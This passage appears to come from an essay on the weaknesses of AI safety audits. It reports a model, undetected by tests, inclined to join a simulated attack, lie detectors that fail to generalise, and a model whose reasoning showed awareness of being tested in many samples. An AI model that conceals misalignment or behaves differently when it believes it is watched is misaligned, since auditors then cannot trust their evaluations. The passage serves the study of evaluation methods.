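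The safeguards can also make a bad test look rigorous. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a highly independent but badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in an experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. Registering those tests in advance and scoring them blind would not have helped. In another of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the average score of lie-detection programs fell from 0.99 on one kind of lie to 0.67 on kinds absent from their training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

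Auditors can reduce this danger by measuring their tests' miss rates and reporting the checks they made for invalid results. OpenAI also wants them to state when a model was still improving at the largest budget they tried, since its score is then a lower bound. In one UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, giving models ten times as much text to work with improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising.

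Auditors don't yet have a good way to handle models that recognise a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release, and it still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed signs that it knew someone was testing its alignment. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it believed nobody was checking, and a second team using the same test would have the same problem.
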